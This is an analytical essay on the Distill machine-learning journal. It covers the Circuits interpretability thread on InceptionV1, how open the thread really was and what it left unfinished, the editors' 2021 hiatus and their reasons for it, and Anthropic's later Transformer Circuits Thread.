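# The Distill Circuits thread as an experiment in open, serialised research, and the journal's 2021 hiatus

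## What was Distill, and what was a "thread" meant to change?

Distill was an online, peer-reviewed machine-learning journal, run by volunteer editors, that specialised in articles with interactive diagrams. In March 2020 the editors opened the Circuits thread, a series of short articles and outside comments on the inner workings of one image-recognition network, with a public chat channel where anyone could join the work. The thread belonged to interpretability, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network, and was also a trial of a new way to publish such research. Nine articles had appeared by April 2021. The series never formally ended, and the editors paused the whole journal on 2 July 2021.

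### The journal

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then at Google's AI research group Google Brain, launched Distill on 20 March 2017 with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as partners. A few articles had been on the site since the previous autumn. The journal launched alongside tools for building interactive articles and a prize for clear explanation, which had a $125,000 endowment. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy, in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, listed its $25,000 share under potential risks from advanced AI.

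The founders' main concern was credit. Researchers build careers on papers, and a paper normally means a PDF, which cannot hold an interactive diagram. *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning* (Carter and Olah, 2017) argued that people who made such diagrams had nowhere to publish them, so the work did not count as a real academic contribution. In Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the editors complained that researchers had to wrap unusual work in a "proxy paper" to get credit for it, which took extra effort and did not help the reader. The founders therefore wanted academia to recognise Distill as a journal. Michael Nielsen, a member of its steering committee, pointed in *Distill: An Interactive, Visual Journal for Machine Learning Research* (2017) to its serial number, its registration with the citation service CrossRef and its place in Google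 Scholar. In *Distill Hiatus* (2021), the editors wrote that they no longer believed this strategy worked.

Olah (2017) describes often feeling that explaining other people's discoveries was somehow illegitimate compared with making new ones, even though readers had opened the articles on Olah's blog more than two million times. Olah also thought a personal blog was a bad place for joint work, because its owner gets most of the credit. A journal could be neutral ground for authors from several institutions.

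The editors kept each article in its own repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and track every change to it, and reviewers posted their criticisms in the repository's issue tracker. This record became public when the article was published, so readers could follow the article from early draft through the arguments with reviewers to later corrections. Some articles linked to notebooks, documents of runnable code that open in a browser. By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened a notebook, about 3% of those who viewed those articles, according to the editors' *Distill Update 2018*.

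Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, doubted that Distill was neutral ground. He examined its first ten pieces in *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), written for The Scholarly Kitchen, and counted 26 author credits. Google employees held 21 of them, and people who were or became Distill editors held 12. Anderson found no legal entity behind the journal, noted that Google owned its web domain, and suspected that it was a Google house journal under another name. The editors did not reply to his questions. The evidence that Google controlled Distill was circumstantial, but the bylines clearly showed the overlap between editors and authors. Both founding editors later co-wrote the Circuits thread's opening article.

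Two months after Anderson's post, the editors acknowledged the conflicts of interest that come with a small community and wrote a procedure for appointing an outside "acting editor" when one arose. By then Distill had passed a million readers with only 12 papers. Editors were spending 20 to 80 unpaid hours coaching authors on a single article, and then had to decide whether to accept it. They gave up that coaching as official policy. They also wanted more short articles on narrow topics, and worried that their standards led authors to hold back results until they were fully mature. They had no remedy for that yet and asked readers for ideas.

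### The 2019 discussion article

Their first experiment with another format was a public discussion of someone else's paper. In May 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong but a neural network misclassifies it. The paper argued that networks make these mistakes because they rely on patterns that predict the right answer but that people cannot perceive. As evidence, it showed that a network trained on adversarial examples could do well on ordinary data.

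The paper drew a lot of attention, and Olah and Ludwig Schubert organised a response. They approached some experts directly and found other commenters who were already working on the results. On 6 August 2019 Distill published six signed comments, each with a reply from the original authors, as *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). The byline listed the commenters and original authors together in alphabetical order.

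Some commenters had put in weeks of work. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, independently rebuilt the central experiment and got the same result. Nakkiran also constructed adversarial examples from which a network learns nothing useful about real data, so at least some adversarial examples are "bugs". The MIT group ran new experiments in response to the comments and wrote in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) that the exchange had refined their understanding. Ordinary peer review seldom produces independent replications, so the editors had good reason to be pleased. But they had picked a paper that was already widely debated. With a thread, they would be asking outsiders to put the same effort into unfinished work that few people had heard of.

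### Reading a network neuron by neuron

The Circuits thread studied InceptionV1, a network of about 10,000 neurons that sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron is a small unit of calculation. It multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights, one for each connection, then adds up the results and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Training sets the weights automatically, and nobody decides what a given neuron is for. Researchers reverse-engineer the network by finding the property of the image, or feature, that a neuron responds to, and then working out how the weights build complicated features from simple ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the thread's opening article, called a group of features and the weights that connect them a circuit.

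Their first example was the curve detector. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. These neurons take much of their input from cruder curve detectors earlier in the network, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each pair of detectors. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, so the later neuron responds most strongly when small pieces of curve line up along that shape. Pieces with the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress it. This account can be tested, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to set all the weights by hand and get a curve detector. Olah and colleagues reported that their handmade version closely mimicked the original.

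Some neurons respond to more than one kind of thing (one in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars), so a feature may correspond to a combination of neurons instead of a single one.

Findings like the curve circuit can be rigorous, but they are small. Many of these circuits have fewer than a dozen features. A complete account of ten neurons covers a thousandth of InceptionV1 and doesn't by itself explain why the network labels a photograph as a dog. Machine learning papers usually make a claim about a whole model or method. Sam Greydanus, who had written a full article for Distill, remarked in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* that it was difficult to publish in deep learning without a table of record scores. A full Distill article was not an obvious format for ten neurons either, since the journal's guide for authors warned that writing one often took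 more than 100 hours. A researcher with one good circuit could save it for a larger paper or leave it unpublished.

### The rules of a thread

The thread format published small findings as separate short articles. When the Circuits thread opened on 10 March 2020, the editors invited articles on individual circuits or small families of features, interspersed with critical comments from experts in adjacent fields. They told readers to treat all of it as early-stage, exploratory research. The thread's front page was a "living document" that would list new pieces as they came out. The work took place in #circuits, an open channel on Distill's Slack (a group-chat service), where newcomers without a project could ask for a small one. The editors compared the format to a mixture of an academic workshop, a volume of essays by several authors, and a series of linked posts on Twitter.

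Anyone could suggest an article in the channel. Authors already published in the thread then decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. On the opening day, those authors were the six people who had written *Zoom In*, all of them at OpenAI. If they agreed to reject an article, its author had no appeal outside the group under the rule.

Readers could cite a single article under its authors' names or cite the whole thread. The thread's citation was supposed to list all participants alphabetically and add new names as the thread grew. The Circuits citation does not strictly follow this order, since Egan and Lim come last, after Voss. Alphabetical order also shares credit imperfectly, because most people will shorten the list to "Cammarata et al."

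| Step | Full Distill article | Article in a thread |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | A complete article in a GitHub repository, then an email to the editors | A suggestion in the open Slack channel |
| Decision | An editor, or an outside acting editor where there was a conflict of interest | The authors of earlier articles; an uninvolved editor if they disagreed |
| Review | Outside reviewers before publication, readers' objections on GitHub afterwards | Discussion in the channel, and signed comments by experts beside the articles |
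| Timing | About 1–4 weeks for the editors' first assessment, then 1–3 months of peer review | No timetable |
| Credit | The article's authors | The article's authors, plus a share in the citation for the whole thread |

Reviewers scored full articles on Distill's *Reviewer Worksheet*, giving marks from 1 to 5 for points such as the significance of the contribution, the writing, the support for each claim and honesty about limitations. Greydanus advised authors to allow about twice as long for both writing and review as they would for a conference paper. The worksheet already allowed for short articles of narrow scope, so length alone had not been the obstacle. The larger changes in the thread were that authors could publish before their work was mature, and that the people already doing the research, rather than an editor, chose what went in. Expert criticism would appear next to the article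 under the critic's name, but the rules did not require any before publication.

The editors thought threads might turn out to be a great format or a terrible one, and they planned to try two and then reconsider. They set no date for reconsidering and did not say how they would measure success.

### The second thread

The other trial, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues' *Thread: Differentiable Self-organizing Systems* (2020), began on 27 August 2020. It had the same rules as Circuits and its own open channel, #selforg, and it is the only comparison available. Its subject was the neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell repeatedly updates itself based on its immediate neighbours. All the cells follow one rule, which the researchers train like a neural network until the cells together produce a particular result. They hoped to bring machine-learning researchers together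 with developmental biologists, who study how real cells do something similar.

The first article on the list, *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, 2020), was published on 11 February 2020, before the thread opened. It showed that a pattern could grow from a single cell and repair itself after damage. Three of its four authors worked at Google, and the fourth, the biologist Michael Levin, worked at Tufts University. *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2020), which Greydanus co-authored, appeared on the day the thread opened. In it, cells arranged in the shape of a handwritten numeral pass messages until they all classify it as the same digit. *Self-Organising Textures* (Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2021), published on 11 February 2021, described cells that learn to generate patterns such as bubbles or woven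 threads. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Cellular Automata* (Randazzo, Mordvintsev and colleagues, 2021), published in May 2021, described ways to hijack a trained automaton, such as planting a few deceptive cells in it.

The thread's articles were substantial, with several experiments and interactive demonstrations, and were closer to full Distill articles than to notes on ten neurons. The first three came out six months apart. The thread's citation names five participants, not in alphabetical order. Its front page includes a promise of critical comments from experts in adjacent fields but lists none, and it lists only the first three articles.

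## How open was the Circuits thread in practice, and what did it leave unfinished?

The Circuits thread published nine articles in thirteen months. Three came out between March and June 2020, and nothing followed for almost six months. The other six came out between 8 December 2020 and 8 April 2021, including three in nine days around the end of January.

| Published | Topic | Authors |
|---|---|---|
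| March 2020 | Introduction to features and circuits | 6 from OpenAI |
| April 2020 | Overview of the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers | 6 from OpenAI |
| June 2020 | How curve detectors behave | 6 from OpenAI |
| December 2020 | Rotated, resized or recoloured copies of the same feature (equivariance) | 5 from OpenAI |
| January 2021 | Neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse patterns (high-low frequency detectors) | 5 from OpenAI |
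| January 2021 | How the network builds its curve detectors | 6 from OpenAI |
| February 2021 | Methods for visualising weights | 6 from OpenAI, 1 from Mount Royal University, 1 from Stanford |
| April 2021 | Related neurons gathering in one branch of a layer (branch specialisation) | 6 from OpenAI |
| April 2021 | Horizontal stripes in the last layer's weights (weight banding) | 6 from OpenAI |

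### Who wrote the articles

Authorship of the Circuits thread was no wider than that of ordinary Distill articles, although Distill had hoped that threads would allow "wider participation". The thread's citation names nine people. Longterm Wiki's *Circuits*, which includes a saved copy of the thread's front page, lists seven of them as affiliated with OpenAI. The other two are Ben Egan of Mount Royal University and Swee Kiat Lim of Stanford. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Ludwig Schubert co-wrote all nine articles. The seven OpenAI researchers hold 52 of the 54 author credits, or 96%, compared with 81% for Google in Kent Anderson's 2018 count of Distill's credits.

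These affiliations are slightly out of date for some of the period. Shan Carter and Schubert were both at OpenAI when the thread opened. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a June 2020 talk for the computer-vision conference CVPR, Olah listed Carter among friends at other organisations. Schubert's byline in December 2020 named no employer.

Egan and Lim appear in a single article, *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021), which credits them with a notebook that lets readers try its methods in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Olah had written the corresponding notebook for TensorFlow, another such library. Their work was useful, and it was the sort of small project that the editors had offered to newcomers. But the contribution notes do not credit any outsider with a main finding or with writing an article's text.

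The OpenAI team had a long head start. In 2018 Olah began working out how individual neurons use their weights, and in the middle of that year he noticed the family of curve detectors. When the thread opened, the team had nearly two years of results to write up, along with its own system for running experiments on many machines. It also had Microscope, an OpenAI tool for browsing a network's neurons. Olah found branch specialisation only because an early version of Microscope made it easy to look through whole layers. Outsiders could use open-source libraries for the basic techniques, but they had little time to catch up before the series ended. Nothing published suggests that the authors turned down an outside article, so their power to choose what went into the thread may never have mattered much.

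### What the channel contributed

The #circuits channel was easy to join, and in June 2020 Olah counted more than 300 members, about 20 of them active. About ten researchers from several institutions had circuits projects, and several drafts were unpublished. Olah did not say how many of the ten belonged to the OpenAI team. If the count included the six people who wrote the opening article, only about four outsiders had projects.

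*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the channel had more than 600 members by the end of January 2021, but gives no new figure for active participants. Joining a chat channel takes a minute, so the doubling is weak evidence that more people were doing research.

The acknowledgements are more informative. Vincent Tjeng appears in those of all seven articles published from June 2020 onwards, and Stefan Sietzen appears in five. Tjeng and Daniel Filan commented in detail on drafts of the equivariance article and pointed out several poor explanations. Patrick Mineault noticed a parallel between branch specialisation and V2, an area of the primate visual cortex in which separate stripes of cells handle colour and orientation. The team added the comparison to the article and credited him. Egan, who co-wrote the notebook, also read drafts of the last two articles.

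Neuroscientists had started helping before the channel opened. In 2019 Brian Wandell pressed the team on its failure to use tuning curves, a standard neuroscience tool that plots how strongly a neuron responds as, for example, an image rotates. The team later used them in several articles. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote that Wandell's advice had made their work much stronger. They also thanked Sietzen, Shahab Bakhtiari and Flora Liu for detailed feedback in the channel.

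In effect, a small group of regulars reviewed the thread's articles before publication, while the authors could still act on criticism. This was less transparent than Distill's usual public review on GitHub, because readers of a Circuits article mostly saw only a list of names.

### The comment by Nolan and Hawes

The thread seems to have published only one signed expert comment, by the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes of the University of Edinburgh. It accompanied Voss and colleagues' *Branch Specialization* (2021), which examined networks whose designers had split some layers into parallel branches, so that neurons in one branch cannot use the results of another until the branches rejoin. Voss and colleagues found that related neurons tended to be in the same branch. In one layer of InceptionV1, all 30 curve-related neurons were in a branch that held only 96 of the layer's 480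 neurons. The team put the probability of this happening by chance at less than one in 10²⁰.

Nolan and Hawes were enthusiastic. They found it striking that specialisation emerged in networks without a dedicated mechanism, because many neuroscientists would expect each area of the brain's cortex to need its own developmental mechanism. They asked whether giving each branch its own kind of neuron would improve performance, as fine-tuning neurons may do in the brain. They also suggested disrupting chosen units in a network to study diseases such as Alzheimer's, which damages particular populations of neurons early on.

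The comment was informed and constructive, but not very critical. Nolan and Hawes mentioned major differences between brains and artificial networks without disputing any of the article's results. They did not discuss a weakness in the evidence that the team itself had raised. The branch with the curve neurons also used larger filters than its neighbours, so filter size might explain the grouping. The team replied that an adjacent layer had a branch with the same filter size and a different speciality. Nolan had read a first draft, however, and may have raised objections that the team dealt with before publication. Even so, the comment was much less substantial than those in Distill's 2019 discussion, for which two sceptics had rebuilt the central experiment.

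The team had access to other experts who could have written comments. Taco Cohen had co-written a 2016 paper on networks with symmetries built into their design, which made Cohen an obvious choice for the article on equivariance. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) thanked Cohen for comments and encouragement in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, but the article has no signed response. There is little sign of public debate on GitHub either. Four of the 30 Distill repositories updated most recently by mid-2024 belonged to the Circuits thread. None of the four was for comments, and none had more than four open issues, while one of Distill's introductions to graph neural networks had 20.

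### Articles that never appeared

The team published much of what it had announced. In *Zoom In*, it promised detailed studies of curve detectors, the circuits behind them, and high-low frequency detectors, and it published all three. It did not carry out some of its other plans, at least within the thread.

| Plan | Announced | Result by the end of the series |
|---|---|---|
| Broad overviews of all the features the team understood | March 2020 | One overview, covering the first five layers |
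| Work by Stefan Sietzen | March 2020 | No article |
| A third article on curve detectors, comparing them across networks | June 2020 | No article |
| An article on how neurons interact across several layers | February 2021 | No article |
| Follow-up experiments on weight banding | April 2021, as ideas | The team had not run them |
| More articles and expert comments | Still on the thread's front page | No articles after 8 April 2021, and one comment in all |

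The third curve article was probably the most serious loss. In the opening article, Olah and colleagues claimed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. If each network learned its own features, years of work on InceptionV1 would explain only that network. Curve detectors were the natural features to compare across networks because they were the best studied in the thread.

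Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, supplied part of the missing evidence with a different family of neurons. They found similar detectors in three other networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. They also showed that the detectors combined the same two components in networks of different designs, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. These findings covered only one simple feature in networks trained on photographs, and left open whether more complicated features also recur.

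The missing article on interactions across layers left a practical problem. The team estimated how one neuron affects another several layers later by multiplying together the weights of the layers between them, but *Visualizing Weights* showed that this can fail. Some neurons detect an object's boundary by responding to a change between fine and coarse patterns in either direction, so a neuron that responds to fine patterns excites the boundary detector in some images and inhibits it in others. When the weights are multiplied, the two effects cancel, and the earlier neuron appears to have no influence. Voss and colleagues named several techniques that could handle such cases and left them for "a future article". Without these techniques, it is difficult to follow a circuit reliably through a deep network.

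The follow-up experiments on weight banding are a different case, because the team never promised to run them. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images turned by 90 degrees and found that the stripes in the weights turned too. When they removed the step that averages over all positions at the end of the network, the stripes disappeared in two of three standard designs but stayed in the third. They also listed follow-up experiments that had come up in conversation. The list suited a format meant for unfinished research, since a newcomer could have run one of the experiments.

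### How much of InceptionV1 the team understood

The thread had set out to go through InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. In June 2020 Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in early vision. The April 2020 overview defined early vision as the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons. On these figures, the team understood about 850 neurons in early vision and more than 2,000 in deeper layers. The thread never published a systematic overview of the deeper neurons, although they were most of the neurons the team said it understood, and the later layers are where the network recognises things such as dogs and cars.

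The figure of 3,000 is also hard to check, because it depends on what counts as understanding a neuron. The team had written whole articles about some of the early neurons and spent only a few minutes on others. The team also described some of the families in its overview as categories of convenience.

The proportion had not changed by the time Olah wrote about interpretability for Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for research proposals. Olah estimated that about 30% of InceptionV1's neurons had been reverse-engineered, and called the network by far the closest thing to a fully reverse-engineered one. The articles published after June 2020 had mostly examined known neurons in more depth or looked for larger patterns, which improved the account of the network but added few neurons to the total.

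### Why the series stopped

The participants do not seem to have published a reason for ending the series, so any explanation is partly inference. They did write about how much work the articles took. The team expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them. For one neuron, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, and after looking at so many curves had trouble telling whether the faint ones were real or afterimages. The team said that a neuron family's basic function was usually clear at a glance. Most of the time went into showing that the first impression was right and explaining the evidence. At that rate, a careful study of every family in InceptionV1 would have needed many more people than the thread attracted.

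The team was also open about the limits of its approach. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov and colleagues called small scale one of the major limitations of circuits research, and hoped that patterns across whole layers would help. Olah wrote in a 2021 text for Open Philanthropy that the curve circuit, with about 50,000 parameters, was the largest anyone had reverse-engineered. Language models of the time were many orders of magnitude larger.

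Meanwhile, the group was breaking up. Olah joined Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Carter later worked there too, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists both on the interpretability team. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* dates the original series from March 2020 to April 2021 and its own first paper to December 2021. That paper was about transformers, the type of network used in language models. A researcher moving to this subject had less reason to finish an account of an image classifier from 2014.

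The flurry of articles in early 2021 fits this explanation, because several look like old drafts that the team wanted to finish. Olah had mentioned unpublished drafts the previous June, and the December article on equivariance already referred to both weight banding and branch specialisation. *Visualizing Weights* grew out of a document by Olah. Chelsea Voss converted it to Distill's format and improved the diagrams. Voss also wrote *Branch Specialization* from an initial article by Olah and improved Petrov's first version of *Weight Banding*. The contribution notes record this division of labour, but not whether the departures prompted it.

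The journal's pause cannot have been the immediate cause of the thread's end. The last Circuits article came out twelve weeks before the announcement, and the editors said that published threads could continue. They mentioned the thread on self-organising systems as an ongoing collaboration but did not mention Circuits. However, Olah and Cammarata were among the four people who drafted the announcement, which described burnout among Distill's volunteers. This burnout may have contributed to the end of the thread.

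## Why did the editors pause Distill, and how strong were their reasons?

The editors paused Distill because they were burnt out and no longer believed that running a journal was the best way to support interactive articles. On 2 July 2021 they announced a one-year hiatus that they said they might extend indefinitely. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the announcement. The editors would finish reviewing the papers they already had, let existing threads add articles, and perhaps publish an occasional commentary. Distill's article template stayed open source, so authors could put similar articles on their own websites or submit them to venues such as VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI.

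### What the journal had failed to change

The founders had expected that a peer-reviewed journal would earn academic credit for interactive articles, and that this credit would lead to more of them. By 2021 the editors doubted both steps. In Distill's hiatus post they wrote that more flexible institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones were unmoved by Distill's status as a journal. Olah made the same point in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a podcast interview released by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in August 2021. He thought a journal's status could change the minds of very few institutions.

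This is plausible, but the editors gave no examples or figures. They could have asked their authors whether a Distill article had ever counted towards a job or a promotion. The data they did publish concerned readers. According to Distill's 2018 update, other researchers had cited its papers 23 times on average, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal with 12 papers can more easily publish only influential ones.

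Olah's blog is better evidence that influence didn't require a journal. His tutorial on LSTMs, a type of neural network for sequences such as text, had several million readers. By the time he stopped writing machine-learning articles there in 2017, some of them were already standard references in university courses. But Olah did not have a conventional academic career, so his success is weak evidence about whether a journal article could help a young lecturer get promoted.

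The editors also concluded that authors lacked time and skill more than places to publish. An interactive article takes a lot of work and an unusual combination of scientific and design expertise. Olah told 80,000 Hours that even if institutions treated a tutorial like a normal paper, few people would write one for the credit, because it took five times the effort. He thought people wrote them because they badly wanted to. Greydanus called writing for Distill "Type 2 fun", a climbers' term for something enjoyable mainly in retrospect.

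Distill's low output fits this account, but its prize for clear explanation received 59 entries in 2018, several of them lecture series many hours long. The editors had no good process for judging these and had not awarded the prize by that August. Many people were evidently making explanations, although probably few could have produced a Distill article.

Being a journal also made the effort problem worse. The editors wanted Distill to be recognised as a primary publication, not seen as a place for blog posts that accompany papers, so they accepted only articles that differed substantially from anything the authors had formally published elsewhere. A researcher who already had a conference paper could not just turn it into an interactive article for Distill. The founders had objected to the extra work of "proxy papers", but their rule created extra work for researchers who had published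 a conventional paper first.

Oderinwale (2025), in *Distilling Research at Scale*, agreed about the workload, noting that each article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist. But Oderinwale put more weight on credit, arguing that academics are busy and that a project like Distill will mainly attract people from outside universities unless universities reward clear explanation. The many Google and OpenAI bylines in Distill are consistent with this, but also with the editors' view, since company researchers may have had more time and easier access to designers. Both sides could agree that one small journal was unlikely to change how universities hire.

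### Editors as coaches, judges and authors

Readers didn't see most of the editors' work. On some early articles, the editors spent more than 50 hours improving the diagrams, writing and scientific argument, unpaid and on top of their regular jobs. Much of this help came too late, because the article's foundations were already set by then. An editor who had championed an author for weeks might also have to reject the article.

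The editors had described the same "paralyzing dual roles" in 2018. They officially dropped coaching, but this helped less than they had hoped. By 2021, each article still took significant work, and reviews had become much slower and more like a typical journal's. The editors were no longer sure that the process was worth authors' time. They were also uncomfortable that people kept citing Distill as a model for future journals, because they no longer believed in the model themselves.

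Editors sometimes coached authors so heavily that they came close to being co-authors, and authors offered to add them to the byline. That would have been fair credit for tens of hours of work, but an editor who is also an author cannot decide independently whether to publish. Even if a colleague made the decision, Distill would be publishing another article by its own staff.

Critics already thought Distill published too many papers by its own editors. Its front page lists 30 items besides the two editorials, and 13 of them name Olah, Shan Carter or Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor in 2018. If each thread article counts separately, the total is 21 out of 41, or just over half. ML Anthology's *Distill 2021* lists ten papers for the journal's last year, and Olah co-wrote six of them. Of the other four, two came out after the pause and two belonged to the thread on self-organising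 systems. Distill therefore published no article outside its threads in the first half of 2021 that Olah had not co-written.

The editors defended articles written by editors as a public good. Few people had both the skills and the interest to write them, so naturally some of those people also ran the journal. The editors had even held back several of their own articles that they thought would be valuable to readers. They suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing.

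That may be true, but outsiders can still have reason to distrust the process behind a good article. Distill's acting-editor rule dealt with this reasonably well for ordinary submissions, and the journal disclosed the acting editor's name on publication. The Circuits thread had a weaker safeguard, because its existing authors, including both founding editors, chose what to add. The thread therefore increased the number of articles by editors and reduced the independent scrutiny of them.

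Several volunteers had burned out, and the editors partly blamed conflicts between their own goals. They wanted to mentor people but had to reject some of them, and they wanted to write for Distill while keeping it independent. They also admitted that they set extremely high standards and had trouble deciding how much they owed each author. In the time they spent on someone else's article, they could have written a short one of their own. However, unpaid work on top of a research job might have exhausted them under any structure, so the burnout is not strong evidence against journals in general.

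### Could someone else have run it?

The editors considered handing Distill over but decided against it. They wrote that much of its value lay in illustrating a "weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they preferred to preserve the journal as it was rather than dilute it with weaker editing. They also worried that a half-hearted Distill might discourage others from starting something better.

In 2018 the editors had called a larger editorial team one of the most important ingredients for long-term success, and had hoped to expand slowly into other disciplines. They were selective, and wanted two editors for each new subject so that it did not depend on one person. Their refusal to hand over the journal is understandable, but it was mostly a matter of taste. A new team might have run a plainer Distill that was still useful to authors. In 2025 Oderinwale could still point to the lack of a successor.

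In 2018, Kent Anderson had recommended in The Scholarly Kitchen that Distill adopt a more conventional structure by separating from Google and adding an editorial board and a layer of management. He found it tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal". The education-technology writer Stephen Downes replied that people already took it seriously, and that scholarly publications were the ones that needed to adapt. Downes was right about Distill's reputation, but Anderson's advice addressed two problems that the editors later described. A manager could have kept reviews moving, and a board could have made some of the decisions that fell to the authors' friends and colleagues.

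Paid, full-time editors might have helped even more. Coaching at 50 hours per article would have taken about 2,050 hours for all 41 articles, a little more than one person's working year, spread over the journal's five-year life. The full workload was larger, because editors also helped authors whose articles never appeared, organised reviews and maintained the software. Still, two full-time editors could probably have managed it, and one could have coached an author while the other decided whether to publish the article. The editors did not discuss this option in the hiatus post.

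The main obstacle to hiring staff would have been finding the right people. Researchers with the necessary knowledge and eye for design usually want to do research, and training less experienced staff would have taken a lot of the editors' time. Paying salaries would not have made conservative universities care about Distill, but it could have prevented much of the burnout and sustained the mentoring that the editors considered one of the most important things Distill did.

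### The argument for self-publication

The editors thought most papers should appear without a journal, either on standalone websites or on a hypothetical "Distill Arxiv". The real arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without formal review, supported only PDFs. The editors pointed to the researcher David Ha as a model. He had used the Distill template and GitHub's web hosting to publish articles with collaborators. Each article had its own site, so it did not seem to belong to one author's blog or employer. This removed one of Olah's original reasons for wanting a journal.

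They conceded that review by a journal has benefits, but some of their replies were thin.

| Benefit the editors conceded | Their reply | Support they offered |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against errors and misinformation | Review may not catch many errors, and reviewers should concentrate on important or controversial papers | Experience with discussion articles |
| Filtering out papers that are not worth reading | No direct reply | None |
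| Feedback for junior researchers | Journals probably don't provide it very effectively | None |
| Making research groups answer each other's criticism | Reviewers work much harder when a paper matters and their review counts as a contribution | Experience with discussion articles |
| Fairness, when authors and reviewers do not know each other's names | Journals probably don't promote it very effectively | None |

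The replications in Distill's 2019 discussion of adversarial examples support the idea of focusing on papers that matter. But Distill organised that discussion, and Olah told 80,000 Hours that the journal had given the editors "a little bit of credibility" for such experiments. This is hard to reconcile with the hiatus post's claim that Distill's value had not come from its status as a journal.

The editors also preferred informal review, in which authors show a draft to colleagues. Authors have a strong reason to organise it quickly, and the colleagues are trying to help someone they know instead of deciding whether to accept the paper. This works well for authors with knowledgeable friends, but a student at a university with no other interpretability researchers may have nobody to ask. Friends may also be reluctant to say that a result is wrong.

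Their comparison with physics, where posting on arXiv has become the dominant mode of publication in many areas, was also incomplete. Physicists commonly submit the same papers to journals, so the example of physics does not show that a field can do without them. A standalone website also lacks some services that Distill provided. Oderinwale pointed out that Google Scholar tends to favour PDFs from journals, and that registering a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, requires fees, stable hosting and regular maintenance. Self-publication was a good option for well-known researchers who wanted speed and freedom of format, but the editors had not shown that it would be better than a journal for newcomers.

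### The missing verdict on threads

The editors never published the assessment of threads they had promised on Distill's page for the Circuits thread and again in *Thread*. In the hiatus post, they praise the "ongoing collaboration" on self-organising systems as an example of what Distill had made possible, but do not assess whether threads had worked.

Olah came closest to judging the format in the 80,000 Hours interview, where he said that threads seemed to have been "quite successful". The interview was apparently recorded before the hiatus was announced, since the host asked whether Distill would shut down. Olah gave no measure of success, and he had co-authored every article in one of the two threads. His team at Anthropic later modelled its *Transformer Circuits Thread* on the original Circuits thread, so they evidently thought the format was worth repeating.

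The editors' reasons for the pause suggest a more mixed assessment of threads. Threads relieved the editors of most decisions, but the main bottleneck was still the effort of producing articles, as the long work on curve detectors had shown.

Distill published two more articles after the announcement, both on 2 September 2021. They were presumably already under review when the pause began. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) and *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (Daigavane, Ravindran and Aggarwal, 2021) are companion introductions to neural networks for data about connected things, such as the atoms in a molecule or the people in a social network. Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* lists no later issue, and neither thread gained another article. By November 2026 Distill's home page described it as a journal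 that "operated 2016-2021" and was on indefinite hiatus.

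## How was interpretability research published after Distill stopped?

Distill's editors expected most research to move to self-publication. In December 2021, Chris Olah's new team at Anthropic opened the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for its own papers and notes, and it was still adding to the site in the summer of 2026. Other interpretability researchers posted on forums and preprint servers, and later also turned to peer-reviewed conferences and workshops.

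### A thread run by one company

The Anthropic team wrote on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that it wanted to turn transformers into computer programs that people can understand, and that the Distill thread had inspired the attempt. The team still thought interpretability benefited from interactive articles, which it would previously have submitted to Distill. With the journal on hiatus, it copied David Ha's approach and built a website for the project.

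The team also kept the habit of sharing unfinished work. Alongside its first paper, it released exercises, software for interactive diagrams and a set of recorded talks. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuit Videos* asked colleagues at other institutions to treat the talks like early results at a research group meeting, and warned that errors were very possible.

An automated feed of the *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists 54 items between December 2021 and 6 July 2026, though some are only links or tools. The site has lasted much longer than the original Distill thread.

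| | Circuits thread | Transformer Circuits Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Distill, a journal with volunteer editors | Anthropic |
| Period | March 2020 to April 2021 | December 2021 onwards |
| Output | 9 articles | 54 items by 6 July 2026, including software, exercises and short notes |
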